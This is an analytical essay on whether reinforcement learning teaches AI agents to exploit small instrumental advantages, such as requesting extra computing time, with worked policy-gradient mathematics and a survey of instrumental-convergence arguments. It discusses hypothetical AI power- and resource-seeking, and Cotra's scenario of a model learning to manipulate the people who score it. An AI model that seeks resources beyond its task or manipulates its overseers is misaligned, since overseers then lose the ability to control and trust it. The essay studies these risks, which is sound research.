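# Does reinforcement learning teach AI systems to exploit small instrumental advantages?

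## What is a small instrumental advantage, and how could training act on it?

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring process assigns a number to the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour that scores well becomes more frequent. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and to teach robots to move, and AI companies now apply it to the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

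An action is instrumentally useful when it helps with almost any goal, as gathering resources and avoiding interruption do. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable artificial agents would tend to take such actions whatever their final goals. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and most of the debate about it has concerned drastic cases, such as machines that seize power or resist shutdown. But most useful actions help only a little. Whether reinforcement learning would teach a system to take an action that improves its results by one or two percentage points depends largely on how the training signal works.

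### Steps that help a little

An action's instrumental advantage is the gain it brings by making some further goal easier to reach. Saving money, for example, helps both a person who wants to open a bakery and a person who wants to travel for a year. Charging a phone overnight has a real but small instrumental advantage. The owner can use the phone the next day to find an address, call a friend or pay for lunch, but on most days half a battery would have been enough for all of it.

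An AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions to carry out a task, can be in the same position. Suppose an agent receives jobs one at a time and can request extra resources, such as more computing time, before starting each one. It completes 80% of its jobs without them and 82% with them. The difference between these success rates is the margin, δ, which here is 0.02. Before training, the agent makes the request in 1 job out of 100, so its starting probability, p0, is 0.01. The request has no downside, and the agent is rewarded only for completing the job.

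The example also assumes that the environment fixes both success rates, so the agent does not get better at the jobs with practice and the extra resources stay just as useful. Real training would quickly break this assumption, since people train an agent to make it better at its jobs. But keeping the rates at 80% and 82% lets us see the effect of the margin alone.

### From a reason to a prediction

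The agent in the example has a reason to make the request, but that doesn't mean it will. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence is that certain things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, and so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates this into two claims, Goal Realization (these things would help agents achieve their goals) and Goal Pursuit (agents will pursue them). He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals weighs the gain for one of them against the others.

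Robbing a bank could bring a large gain, but it also meets a strong moral objection. With an advantage of only 0.02, both the gain and the objection may be small. Hardly anyone objects to charging a phone, so a small, harmless step may meet no resistance. But almost any drawback can outweigh a gain that small, and an argument that the step would help doesn't show whether one does. The philosopher Gallow holds that randomly chosen desires produce biases towards some choices but no guarantees. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes this point, stating that knowing the direction of a bias without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

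Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines three strengths of the claim. His model agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability), and its final goals are drawn at random in a way that favours no outcome in advance. The agent chooses between two options, one of which ranks higher by some proposed instrumental goal. The goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. A 51% chance of choosing the higher-ranked option can therefore be enough for strict convergence. Tarsney proves strict convergence when one option keeps everything the other offers and adds something. Convergence here is strict rather than absolute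 because some agents will have no use for the addition. He proves absolute convergence when the better option widens the agent's possibilities in every direction. He suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power come close to this, though he grants that this takes a good deal of idealization.

If requesting the extra resources in the running example has no downside and they help with any job, an agent of Tarsney's kind requests them every time, even if the margin is only 0.0002. The size of the margin matters once the request has a downside. Suppose that asking brings some chance q of losing the job outright, because the person in charge takes the request badly. An agent that asks then succeeds with probability 0.82 × (1 − q), which exceeds 0.80 only if q is below about 2.4%.

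Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still be convergent. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable benefits from the power to rule out the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes poor benefits from the power to reach the few good ones, and no single ranking fits both. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may predict little about agents whose goals are unknown, unless those agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Small advantages, such as a bit more computing time, fall far short of that.

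### How training turns scores into behaviour

Tarsney's agent already has its goals and perfect reasoning, whereas a trained system acquires its dispositions during training. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the company's online introduction to reinforcement learning, gives close to standard definitions of the terms used to describe that process. A policy is the rule by which an agent decides what to do. In a modern system, the parameters of a neural network encode this rule, which gives a probability to each action in each situation. An episode, or rollout, is one attempt at a task from start to scoring. Reward is the number that the training process assigns to an action or an episode. In the running example, the reward is 1 for a completed job and 0 for a failed one, and the only part of the policy that matters is the probability of making the request.

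In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calls a problem with a single decision and an uncertain payoff a bandit, after the slot machine. A player facing several machines with unknown payout rates has to try them all before settling on the best, and trying the ones that don't yet look best is exploration. Training can score only what the agent does, so if it never asked, there would be no requests to score. If it starts with a 0.01 probability of asking, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about 10 requests.

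Murphy also describes discounting, a feature of many training set-ups that produces small margins without anyone intending them. Algorithms often multiply later rewards by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so any trick that saves two steps is worth about as much as the extra resources in the example. Discounting can also eliminate a margin. If making the request took three additional steps, the value of asking would fall from 0.82 to 0.82 × 0.99³, or about 0.796. That is less than the 0.80 for not asking, so asking would be a slight mistake. The running example does not include discounting.

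An action's advantage drives learning. It is how much more reward the action earns than the policy's current average in that situation. An agent that asks in 1 episode out of 100 earns 0.8002 on average. Asking earns 0.82, so its advantage is 0.0198, and not asking earns 0.80, so its advantage is −0.0002. The advantages change as the policy changes, but the margin between the two rewards stays at 0.02. If the agent asks half the time, it earns 0.81 on average, and the advantage of asking falls to 0.01. Once the agent nearly always asks, its average is almost 0.82, so the advantage of asking is close to zero.

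A policy gradient method raises or lowers the probability of sampled actions according to their advantage. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the chapter on optimizing policies, describes the procedure. The algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records each action with the reward that followed it. It subtracts a baseline from that reward, usually the average return the policy earns from that situation, so a result that matches the baseline changes nothing. It then adjusts the network's parameters to move the log-probability of each recorded action in proportion to the difference, up if the result was better than the baseline and down if it was worse. It then collects new episodes, because the old ones came from the previous policy.

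In the example, a request followed by success gets a push of about +0.2 (1 minus 0.8002), and a request followed by failure gets a push of about −0.8. Only 18 in 100 requests are followed by failure, so the average push over many requests is +0.0198. Most of the successes would have happened anyway, since on average eight in ten jobs with a request would have succeeded without one. The algorithm can't distinguish these successes from the ones the request caused, so it credits the request for all of them. But it credits jobs without a request in the same way, so the policy learns about requesting only from the difference between the average push with a request and the average push without one. Given enough episodes, the request should become more common, at a speed that depends on the size of the advantage and how often the policy already makes the request.

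Language models learn through the same loop. In the version covered in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model is the policy and writes answers to a set of prompts. A separate reward model scores the answers, and an optimizer uses the scores to update the model in gradient steps, often over thousands or millions of batches. If an answer included a request for resources, training would make that request more or less likely along with the rest of the answer.

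### Direct reinforcement and learned goals

Two different processes could make an agent habitually ask for more than it needs. One is direct reinforcement, in which the request raises reward during training and the algorithm makes it more frequent, as in the calculation above. The agent need not represent the fact that resources are useful, and the update is the same whether it reasoned its way to the request or produced it at random.

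Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, relies on this process in her appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, which follow a hypothetical model through its training. She is concerned that the model will manipulate the people who score it. If it tries something manipulative even once, as exploration, and is rewarded, the next update strengthens whatever inclinations led to the attempt. She considers the case where humans notice and penalize the manipulation, but doubts that a later penalty would always undo the change. This matters for small advantages too, because an update that strengthens an inclination may affect more than the act that earned the reward.

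In the other process, training gives the system a goal, and the advantage helps it reach that goal. In a version of the example where the agent can't request resources during training, the algorithm still rewards it for completing jobs. If this produces a system that aims to complete jobs and can work out what would help, it will request resources when somebody adds a way to do so after training, because an 82% success rate is better than 80%. Training never rewarded a request, and the starting probability of 0.01 doesn't matter. The margin still matters because the agent considers it in its reasoning, but it doesn't have to show up first as a difference between average scores. Training might also produce something looser than a goal, such as a habit of checking what else is available before starting, with much the same result.

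Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has argued that instrumental convergence belongs entirely to this second process. In an online exchange with Alex Turner, who proved theorems with colleagues about what is optimal for most reward functions, Ngo wrote that instrumental convergence concerns test-time behaviour, meaning what a system does after training. He said it has to do with achieving the goals an agent learned by being trained to increase reward, rather than with increasing reward itself. He added that those goals could look very different from the possible reward functions. For example, neural networks might easily become rule-followers and only with great difficulty become planners, in which case agents could do well on almost any reward function without ever developing the convergent goals.

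Turner agreed that this second point was important. He answered that his theorems help show what a very capable system would not do if what it ends up pursuing matches the reward function. Because that match can't be assumed, he said, one also has to consider what kinds of policies gradient-based training tends to produce. He did not accept that the idealized theory made people worse at reasoning about real systems. He has since conceded another of Ngo's objections, that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, and now thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function.

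Ngo is right about Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, which starts from an agent that already has goals. But his remark does not rule out direct reinforcement. In the running example, the request increases reward during training, and a policy gradient acts on that whether or not the agent has goals. Turner's later writing tends to support this. In a preface added to his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, which covers a 2019 argument among well-known AI researchers, he rejects the idea that a reward function specifies a goal and calls reward "akin to a per-datapoint learning rate", a setting for how strongly each episode changes the network. On that view, a reward for finished jobs may produce a system that aims to finish jobs, or may just leave it with a set of learned habits. In the review itself, Turner complains that nobody in the 2019 debate had settled on the quantity at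 issue, which he takes to be the probability that seeking power is optimal or, depending on the threat considered, the probability that training produces power-seeking.

During training the two processes can look identical, since both produce an agent that asks for extra computing time. Cotra and Ngo later discussed this problem in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. Ngo objected that Cotra concentrated on models that learn to want reward, and she replied that she was confident her model would behave in ways that got high reward but much less confident about its motives. Ngo answered that any forecast about unfamiliar situations depends on the motives, even if the forecaster doesn't state them. In the running example, such a situation could be a job where extra computing time is available but plainly useless. An agent that asks because asking was rewarded in training would probably keep asking, at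 least for a while, whereas an agent that asks in order to finish the job would have no reason to.

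## If training had no noise, would any positive advantage win?

In the running example, making a request gets an average push of +0.0198 and not making one gets −0.0002. Real training uses a limited batch of episodes, so the pushes it applies scatter around these averages. Researchers call the case where every update uses the true average "exact gradients". In that case, if the agent has only two actions, the better one eventually wins, however small its advantage. This may take a very long time, though, and with three or more actions, the best one can become less likely for a long time before it becomes more likely.

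### The update, worked out

A policy usually assigns each action a score (or logit) and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Action a gets probability π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b), where θ(a) is its score and the sum runs over all actions b. Raising one action's score makes that action more likely and every other action less likely.

The average reward is J = Σ π(b) r(b). Training moves each score in the direction that raises J, at a speed equal to the slope of J. A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and lowers every other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

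∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) (r(a) − J).

The term in brackets is the advantage. It is multiplied by π(a) because the algorithm can credit an action only when the policy takes it.

In the example, the score for asking therefore rises at 0.01 × 0.0198 = 0.000198, and the score for not asking falls at 0.99 × 0.0002, which is the same number. This holds at any probability p of asking. The two advantages are (1 − p)δ and −pδ, so each score moves by p(1 − p)δ, in opposite directions. The difference between the scores equals the log-odds of asking, ln(p/(1 − p)), and so

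d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p)δ.

Time here runs in units of one over the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates make one unit.

The right-hand side is positive whenever δ is positive, because softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Between the starting probability and any target below 1, the speed has a minimum above zero, so the policy reaches the target in finite time, whether the margin is 0.2 or 0.0002.

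### How long it takes

The probability itself changes at p(1 − p) times the speed of the log-odds, or 2δp²(1 − p)². Turning this round gives the time T that the policy needs to get from p0 to p:

T = (1/2δ) ∫ du / (u²(1 − u)²) = (1/2δ) [ (2u − 1)/(u(1 − u)) + 2 ln(u/(1 − u)) ], taken from u = p0 to u = p.

The square bracket is zero at u = 0.5 and −98.99 − 9.19 = −108.18 at u = 0.01, so getting from 1% to 50% takes 108.18/(2δ), or about 54/δ. From a 10% start, the bracket is −13.28 and the time is about 6.6/δ. The table gives the results in units of time, along with the times for the natural policy gradient, a variant explained below.

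| Starting probability | Margin δ | Time to one half | Probability after 1,000 units | Time to one half, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 2,700 | 1.6% | 230 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 270 | 99.6% | 23 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 330 | 95% | 110 |

Most of the time it takes to reach one half passes while the action is still rare. In the first row, the policy takes 2,700 units to go from 1% to one half, and about 1,290 of those are needed to get from 1% to 2%. For a rare action the formula is close to 1/(2·p0·δ), so making either the margin or the starting probability ten times smaller makes the wait about ten times longer. Going from one half to 99% takes another 2,700 units, because the formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p.

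These figures depend heavily on the factor π(a), which the natural policy gradient removes. This method measures the size of an update by how much the policy's behaviour changes, whereas the plain method measures how far the parameters move. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under a softmax policy with a separate score for every action, the natural gradient changes each score in proportion to that action's advantage. In the example, the score for asking rises at (1 − p)δ and the other falls at pδ, so the log-odds of asking grow at a steady rate δ. With δ = 0.02, the odds grow by about 2% per unit of time, and the probability of asking rises from 1% to one half in ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 units. Starting from a lower probability slows learning much less under this rule. From 0.1%, the natural gradient takes about 345 units and the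 plain one about 25,300.

People who expect selection to amplify any slight edge may be thinking of something like the natural gradient. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the natural gradient update matches the replicator dynamics of evolutionary theory, in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. Plain policy gradient amplifies an advantage much more slowly when the type is rare.

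Current practice may be closer to the faster rule. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes the natural policy gradient as the method underlying PPO and TRPO, two widely used training algorithms. Neither algorithm computes the natural update exactly, so 230 and 2,700 are better read as reference points than as forecasts.

### A third action can set the better one back

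With two actions, asking becomes more likely from the first update. That changes if the agent also has a worse option. Suppose the agent abandons the job in 10% of episodes and earns nothing, asks for resources in 1%, and works without asking in the other 89%. Its average reward is 0.7202. Asking has the larger advantage, 0.0998 against 0.0798 for working without asking. But the agent works without asking 89 times as often, so the score for that action rises at a rate of 0.071, while the score for asking rises at 0.001. The update therefore makes working without asking even more likely relative to asking, although asking earns more.

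Training reinforces the common action because it does better than the bad one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) derives when this setback ends for three actions. The best action must be at least (r2 − r3)/(2(r1 − r2)) times as common as the worst, where r1, r2 and r3 are the rewards from best to worst. Here the threshold is 0.80/0.04, or 20 times, but asking starts out ten times rarer than giving up. In an approximate solution of the three update equations, asking falls from 1% to about 0.02% before it recovers, and it overtakes not asking only after roughly 300,000 units, compared with 2,700 without the bad habit. A smaller margin between the best two actions makes the setback worse, because r1 − r2 is in the threshold's denominator.

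Mei and colleagues ran a similar case with three actions, whose rewards were 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and whose starting probabilities were 1%, 5% and 94%. The policy moved first towards the action worth 0.9 and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. When they swapped the starting probabilities of the best two actions, the policy was already close to the best action after 100 updates. In the first run, the second-best action's score initially rises more than four times as fast as the best one's, because the policy takes it five times as often.

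Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and propose a change to the update. They weight each term by a function of the product of its advantage and its surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the action was. In the limiting version, the algorithm drops every update from a worse-than-average action, so the common action no longer gets credit for being better than bad ones. They prove that the time to escape then grows only with the logarithm of how rare the best action is relative to the common one. The natural gradient also avoids the setback, because the gap between the scores for asking and not asking grows at rate δ whatever else the agent might do. Asking overtakes not asking after ln(89)/0.02, or about 224 units.

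The setback depends on the three actions competing for the same probability. If the agent decided whether to ask in one step and whether to give up in a later one, each decision would have its own scores. Asking would then gain from the start as before, though more slowly, because giving up would sometimes waste the benefit of asking. It is hard to say how a language model divides up such choices. An ordinary mistake may well compete with a slightly useful step, for example when either could fill the same few lines of the model's answer.

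### What mathematicians have proved

Agarwal and colleagues gave the first general guarantee for softmax policy gradient. They studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves through a series of states and its action affects both the reward and the next state. With exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, the policy's value converges to the best possible value in every state, however small the margin. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and they conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow.

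Mei and colleagues then proved that the gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, and that it can't shrink faster. In the single-decision case, their bound on the gap is 5/(c²t), where c is the smallest probability that the best action has had so far. In the running example, c is 0.01. At their learning rate of 0.4, the bound guarantees that the agent comes within 0.01 of the best reward after five million updates. By the exact formula, it gets there after about 6,800, when it asks half the time. So the theorem guarantees that the agent approaches the best reward, but the bound is a poor estimate of how long that takes, and it gets much worse as c shrinks.

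Li and colleagues showed that such slow cases exist. They built a chain of states with at most three actions in each, gave every action in a state the same starting probability, and started episodes evenly across all states. Even with exact gradients, the number of updates softmax policy gradient needed just to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 grew doubly exponentially with the horizon, meaning the number of future steps that count after discounting.

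In their chain, the agent can learn the best action in each state only after it has learned to act well in earlier ones. The best action leads to other states and has a return of nearly 1 if the agent acts well there. Another action gives a reward of about one half immediately. While the agent still acts badly in the states the best action leads to, that action has the lower return, so training reduces its probability. By the time the agent has learned to act well in those states, the probability of the best action is so low that it takes a long time to recover. Each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time taken by the state two places before it. If one state took 1,000 units of time, the state two places further on would take about 32,000 and the state four places further on about 5.6 million, ignoring constants.

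This matters for instrumental actions because they help only through what the agent does next. The running example fixed the benefit of extra computing time at 0.02, but an agent that doesn't yet know how to use the extra time gains nothing by asking for it. If asking uses up a step, the advantage is negative at first. Training would then make requests rarer just when the agent is learning the skills that would make them useful. Li and colleagues designed their chain to be as bad as possible, so the delay may be much shorter in ordinary tasks. But the chain shows that an action can have a positive advantage for a skilled agent and a negative one for an agent still in training.

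All of these guarantees rest on three conditions.

- The gradients are exact. With sampled rewards, the natural gradient can settle on a wrong action for good with some positive probability, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves, and the guarantee that Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives for the plain method needs a learning rate that shrinks with the square of the smallest margin.
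- Every action keeps some probability, and training reaches every state. Softmax takes care of the actions. The states depend on the training set-up, and Mei and colleagues give an example in which episodes never start in some state, the gradient there is zero, and the policy can stay wrong in it for ever.
- The policy can represent the best behaviour. In the proofs it has a separate score for each action in each state, which researchers call a tabular policy, so it can adjust any choice without touching another.

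### Is the optimum a guide to the trained agent?

In his exchange with Ngo, Turner argued that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so we should know what that policy does even if no real agent reaches it. He added that the proofs cover tabular methods, which nobody uses for serious applications. He later gave up his wider position, but the argument is still worth testing because we can do so with the update equation.

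In every row of the table above, the optimal policy is to ask every time. Yet after 1,000 units of training, the agent in the first row asks in only 1.6% of episodes, while the agent in the second asks in 99.6%. Asking every time is also optimal with a margin of 0.0002, but an agent that starts out asking 1% of the time would need about 270,000 units to ask even half the time. When margins are small, we can therefore predict very little from the optimal policy unless we also know the starting probability and the length of training.

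Under the natural gradient, the optimum predicts the agents' behavior much better. After 1,000 units, all three agents ask practically every time. Turner's argument therefore depends a good deal on the algorithm, and it is strongest for methods that don't penalize rarity.

With two actions and no noise, the policy moves towards the optimum at every step, so even a half-trained agent asks more than it did before. With a third action, it can ask less. In the example with the bad habit, the agent asks in 10 of every 1,000 episodes before training, and in fewer than 1 after 1,000 units of training. Someone reasoning from the optimal policy would have predicted an increase, and that prediction would stay wrong for tens of thousands of units.

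Ngo replied that almost none of the interesting theorems hold for function approximation, where a network with shared parameters replaces the separate scores. That was a fair description of the field, which has only partly changed since.

### What large networks change

A large network meets none of the three conditions, but only its parameter sharing still matters when there is no noise. The same parameters produce the probabilities for every situation, so an update that makes a request more likely in one situation also changes what the network does in others.

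In *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Mei and colleagues (2025) study the simplest form of sharing, in which each action is described by a few fixed numbers, its features, and the policy learns one weight per feature. In two of their examples, four actions have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and two features each. With one set of features, the policy reaches the action worth 9 from any start. With another, it can get stuck at the action worth 8, even with exact gradients. Every small change from that point leads towards the actions worth 7 and 6, so the policy would have to get worse before it could get better. A key requirement for reaching the best action is that some weighting of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards, and no weighting of the second set does this.

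Suppose the running example has two equally common kinds of job, and the network can't tell them apart when it decides whether to ask. Asking raises the success rate by 0.02 on one kind and lowers it by 0.05 on the other, perhaps because the extra step uses up time. The average margin is −0.015, so training makes requests rarer on both kinds, however long it goes on. If the gain were 0.05 and the loss 0.02, the agent would end up asking on both, including the kind where asking lowers the success rate. So in a network that shares parameters, a positive advantage in a given situation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour to spread there.

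Real networks can tell many situations apart, so this is an extreme case. Agarwal and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best one the network can represent, and their bounds for the natural gradient include terms for how badly the network fits the values of actions. When those error terms are larger than 0.02, the bound reveals little about a margin of 0.02. *Global optimality of softmax policy gradient with single hidden layer neural networks* (2020) proves a more favourable result, that training reaches the best policy under certain assumptions. However, the proof applies to networks with one hidden layer in the limit of very many units, which are far from the networks in use.

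Experiments are somewhat more encouraging than the worst cases. Mei and Osband constructed an exact counterexample to their method, in which shared parameters and conflicting advantages across states leave the policy stuck at a mixture that isn't the best. They then trained a small network to choose actions in response to images of handwritten digits, starting from bad policies, and their method recovered faster than plain policy gradient. They think the counterexample marks the limits of their theory and is not a reason to avoid the method.

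Sharing parameters can also affect the order in which an agent learns things. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed agents that generate their own training data while learning several things with shared parameters. Such agents can learn one thing at a time, with plateaus in between, even where learning them together would be faster. Whatever the policy already does well produces more useful data and so improves further, while progress on the rest is delayed. A request worth 0.02 is likely to be among the things learned later, since it is rare and most of what an agent has to learn about its jobs is worth far more.

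## When is an advantage too small for training to pick up?

The equations for noiseless training assumed that every update matches the true average. A real training run has a limited number of episodes, so random variation in success and failure can easily hide a gain of two percentage points. Engineers also add penalties, rescale rewards and decide when an episode ends, and any of these choices can shrink or enlarge a small margin. These effects matter only for direct reinforcement, since a system with a learned goal needs no training signal about requests.

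### How many episodes it takes to notice

Suppose a statistician wanted to show from the agent's record that requests help. By the usual standards, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of requests it needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.82 × 0.18 + (0.80 × 0.20)/99] / 0.02² ≈ 2,900.

In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that match the two standards. The square bracket contains the variances of the two success rates. The second variance is divided by 99 because the agent works without asking 99 times as often as it asks. An agent that asks 1% of the time needs about 290,000 episodes to make 2,900 requests. If it asked half the time, about 12,000 episodes would be enough.

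Policy gradient changes the policy a little with each episode, without first testing whether the evidence is significant. These changes favour asking on average from the first episode, but noise can make their running total favour not asking. In the running example, the probability that the total favours asking is about 70% after 10,000 episodes, 84% after 37,000 and 99.7% after 290,000, as long as the policy has hardly changed by then. The required sample size therefore indicates how far to trust the direction of learning, but it isn't a threshold that training must pass before learning begins.

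The yardstick also doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. With 1,000 episodes in each update and a learning rate of 0.1, the agent completes 290,000 episodes in 290 updates. By then a statistician could show that requests help, yet the agent asks in only about 1.01% of episodes, up from 1%. It needs about 27,000 updates, or 27 million episodes, before it asks half the time. In this set-up, the weak push slows learning far more than the noise does. Noise matters more when each update uses few episodes and moves the policy a long way.

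Subtracting a baseline removes much of the noise. With raw rewards, a request followed by success would get a push of +1 and a request followed by failure would get 0. The average difference between asking and not asking would stay the same, but the variance of the pushes would be about 5.5 times as large, so the agent would need about 1.6 million episodes to reach the same reliability.

Language models have another source of noise, because every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same reward. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) traces the instability of training on long answers to this. The gradient contains a sum over all the tokens, and the variance of that sum grows with length, as in a random walk. If a request takes up ten tokens of a 5,000-token answer, the other 4,990 get the same reward. All the tokens depend on the same parameters, so part of the update from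 those other tokens changes the weights that produce the request.

The margin can depend on the rest of the answer. *LongRLVR* (2026) studies models that must pick out the relevant passages of a long text and are rewarded only for the final answer. The gradient on the choice of one passage has the same form as the update for requests, p(1 − p) times the effect of that choice on the expected reward. This gradient is at most proportional to the probability that the rest of the selection makes the passage useful. Suppose that extra computing time raises the success rate by 20 points when the agent also divides up the job sensibly, and has no effect otherwise. If the agent divides up one job in ten that way, the margin is 0.02. If it does so for one job in a hundred, the margin is 0.002, and the number of requests the statistician needs rises from 2,900 to about 315,000.

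Training on many kinds of task can pick up an advantage that is too small to detect in any one of them. If the same parameters govern the request in every task, 1,000 kinds of task with 290 episodes each provide as much evidence as 290,000 episodes of one kind. The 290 episodes of any one kind would be too few to reveal the advantage, since they contain only about three requests. How fully a large network shares a choice like this across tasks is an empirical question.

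### Early luck can pick the winner

When each update uses a single episode, noise can do more than slow learning. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, analysed softmax policy gradient with two actions that start out equally likely. If the learning rate is a little below the margin, the total reward lost grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. Above the margin, they construct cases where the loss grows much faster. For a margin of 0.02, the threshold in their construction is almost exactly 0.02, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the loss grows at least about as fast as the number of trials to the power 0.8, which isn't much better than learning nothing.

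Training can miss a small advantage when the better action happens to fail several times early on and the policy then chooses it too rarely for it to recover before training ends. In simulations by Baudry and colleagues, most runs either converged on the better action or kept under-sampling it to the end. They found that a learning rate equal to the margin did well in practice, so crossing the threshold doesn't cause abrupt failure.

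With more than two actions, luck can decide the outcome at much smaller learning rates. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers two nearly equal good actions alongside many bad ones. As the bad actions lose probability, both good ones gain it, and whichever is ahead gains faster. In the paper's equations, the margin gives the better action a lead of about δ during this phase, while noise gives one of the two, at random, a lead of about the square root of the learning rate. Unless the learning rate is below roughly δ², which is 0.0004 in the running example, noise can outweigh the margin, and policy gradient in effect ends up favoring one of them at random. By the time the bad actions have almost no probability, one good action has nearly all of it, and the other has to catch up from almost nothing.

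For a trained agent, this phase would correspond to when it is still learning to do its jobs at all. Whether it ends up asking for resources could depend on whether its first good attempts happened to include a request. But the result requires a number of bad actions that grows with the length of training, and Lattimore believes that three actions in total would not produce it.

His discrete-time guarantee requires a very low learning rate when the margin is small. With three actions, a million episodes and a worst action that earns nothing, the rate must be below about 0.0000003. At that rate, the bound on lost reward exceeds all the reward the agent could earn in a million episodes, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a run of that length. These results all assume one episode per update. Averaging 1,000 episodes into each update cuts the variance of the noise a thousandfold, so the results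 are too pessimistic for training with large batches.

Given unlimited time, plain policy gradient recovers from bad luck. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that it converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. The update to a sampled action contains the factor 1 − π(a), where π(a) is the action's probability, so updates shrink as the policy nears certainty. Even if the policy sampled the same action every time, the combined probability of the others would fall no faster than 1/t after t updates. Since the sum of 1/t has no upper limit, the policy never stops trying at least one other action. The natural gradient's updates don't shrink this way, so early luck can leave it permanently on a worse action.

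The baseline affects this too. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) found that agents behaved differently even when their baselines gave the same variance. A small baseline tends to make the agent repeat its early choices, while a large one tends to make it switch to others. In the running example, the agent completes 80% of jobs anyway, and a baseline of zero would strengthen whatever it did in each of them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's average reward can make the natural gradient reach the best action after all, and suggests that curbing early commitment may matter more than reducing variance.

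In population genetics, chance similarly outweighs selection when a mutation's advantage is smaller than roughly one over the size of the population. Even in a large population, a new mutation that raises its carriers' reproduction by 1% has only about a 2% chance of spreading, because it usually dies out by chance while it is rare. Lattimore's equation likewise has a steady term proportional to the margin and a random term, and a small learning rate corresponds to a large population. But the parallel fails for rare actions. A rare mutation can vanish in a few generations, whereas plain policy gradient hardly changes a rare action's probability, and softmax never reduces it to zero. People also choose the learning rate and the batch size, so they can reduce the noise as far as their computing budget allows.

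### A penalty for change sets a ceiling

Many training set-ups penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the standard objective, in which the algorithm maximizes the expected reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the current policy π and the initial policy π0. The KL divergence is the sum Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π0(a)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart.

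We can work out where training under this objective ends. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so r(a) − β ln(π(a)/π0(a)) has to be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

π(a) = π0(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Σ π0(b) exp(r(b)/β).

Dividing the formula for asking by the formula for not asking gives the odds of asking, which equal the starting odds times exp(δ/β). With exact gradients and only these two choices, training can't push the odds past this value, however long it runs. The table shows the result for a margin of 0.02 and a starting probability of 1%.

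| Penalty β | Largest change in the odds | Probability of asking at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ×1.22 | 1.2% |
| 0.02 | ×2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.005 | ×55 | 36% |
| 0.002 | ×22,000 | 99.6% |

The agent ends up asking more than half the time only if β is below about 0.0044. Only the ratio of δ to β matters, so if the margin δ were ten times larger, β could be ten times larger with the same result. A penalty that hardly restrains the behaviour that matters most for reward can therefore still almost completely block a small instrumental step.

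The formula assumes, like the running example, that the environment determines whether a job succeeds once the agent has made its choice. If the agent's own later steps determine success, the optimum is different, because the algorithm can raise reward with a smaller penalty by making successful continuations more common, with or without a request. At β = 0.1, the odds of asking then rise only by a factor of 0.82/0.80, or about 1.025, because almost every episode ends in success and a request no longer adds much. Under the penalty, training can amplify a small advantage most when the agent can't replace it by getting better at its job.

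### Rewards that barely differ

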